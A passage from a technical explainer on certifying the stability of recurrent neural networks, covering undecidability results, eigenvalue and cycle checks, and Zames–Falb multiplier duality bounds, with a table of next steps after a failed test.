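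We also can't compute in advance how long to wait for a network's runs to reach zero. If every run of a linear network with n neurons reaches exactly zero, it does so within n steps. But for infinitely many n, there is a clipped network with n neurons in which every run reaches zero, though some take more than 2ⁿ steps. The same is true if any other computable function replaces 2ⁿ. So although tests with ever longer filters might eventually certify every stable network, no computable rule could give the filter length that a given network needs.

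Stability is decidable for some restricted classes of W. If W is symmetric, for example, the network is stable exactly when all eigenvalues lie strictly between −1 and 1. But stability remains undecidable even for matrices with Wⁿ = 0, for which every sufficiently small state reaches zero within n steps. The proof uses networks that simulate computers, so the theorem doesn't show how often stability is hard to decide for trained networks.

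### What to do after a failed test

A network that fails the test may still be stable, so the next step is to look for a counterexample. The quickest check is to compute the eigenvalues of W. For a tanh network without biases, an eigenvalue with absolute value above 1 proves instability, because tanh has slope 1 at zero. Such an eigenvalue doesn't by itself prove that a ReLU network is unstable, since the neuron with weight −2 has one and is stable.

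One can also simulate the network from many starting states and look for a run that does not decay. The states of a tanh network cannot diverge, so instability appears as a cycle, a second resting state or irregular motion. For clipped networks, one can search exactly for cycles of a given period by fixing which neurons are at their limits at each step and solving the resulting linear equations, but the number of cases grows exponentially with the period. Even an unlimited search for cycles would miss some unstable networks, because Blondel and colleagues prove that some unstable clipped networks have no cycle or resting state other than zero.

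If no bad run turns up, it helps to know whether a certificate of the chosen kind can exist. *Duality bounds for discrete-time Zames-Falb multipliers* (Zhang, Carrasco and Heath, 2020) derives conditions that rule out every Zames–Falb multiplier. A suitable multiplier must make a certain expression negative at every frequency. No multiplier works if some set of non-negative weights makes the weighted sum of this expression over a few frequencies non-negative for every multiplier. Finding such weights is a linear program, the dual of the search for a multiplier.

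Kharitenko and Scherer turn these weights into a destabilising function. They use the square roots of the weights as the strengths of the frequencies in a periodic signal, and the linear system's response to that signal gives the function's matching inputs. If the function has several variables, it destabilises coupled copies of the loop but not necessarily the original loop. Seiler and Carrasco's construction always gives a function of one variable, but it applies in fewer cases.

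What these searches find determines what is worth trying next:

| Finding | What it means | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| A run of the actual network that does not decay | The network is not globally stable | Retrain it, or certify only a region |
| A different function in the class that destabilises the loop | No proof can cover the whole class | Add constraints specific to the activation function, or tighter limits on a bounded range |
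| A function that destabilises only coupled copies | No Zames–Falb multiplier exists | Try the copositive test, if the problem is small enough |
| None of these | The question remains open | Use a longer filter or link more neurons |

Failing the test with a short filter is weak evidence that a network is unstable. In Kharitenko's example, Zames–Falb multipliers over two time steps certify stability only for slopes up to 0.28, while longer ones certify it for slopes more than six times as large.

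A narrow pass also shows that some related system has a large gain. Kharitenko and Scherer scale the multiplier so that m₀ is at most 1, then measure the margin by which the inequality holds. If the best possible margin is ε, some system of coupled copies with a permitted activation function has a gain of at least 1/√(8ε). A best margin of 0.0002 implies a gain of at least 25 for such a system. The network itself may amplify its inputs much less, since its activation function need not be the worst in the class.
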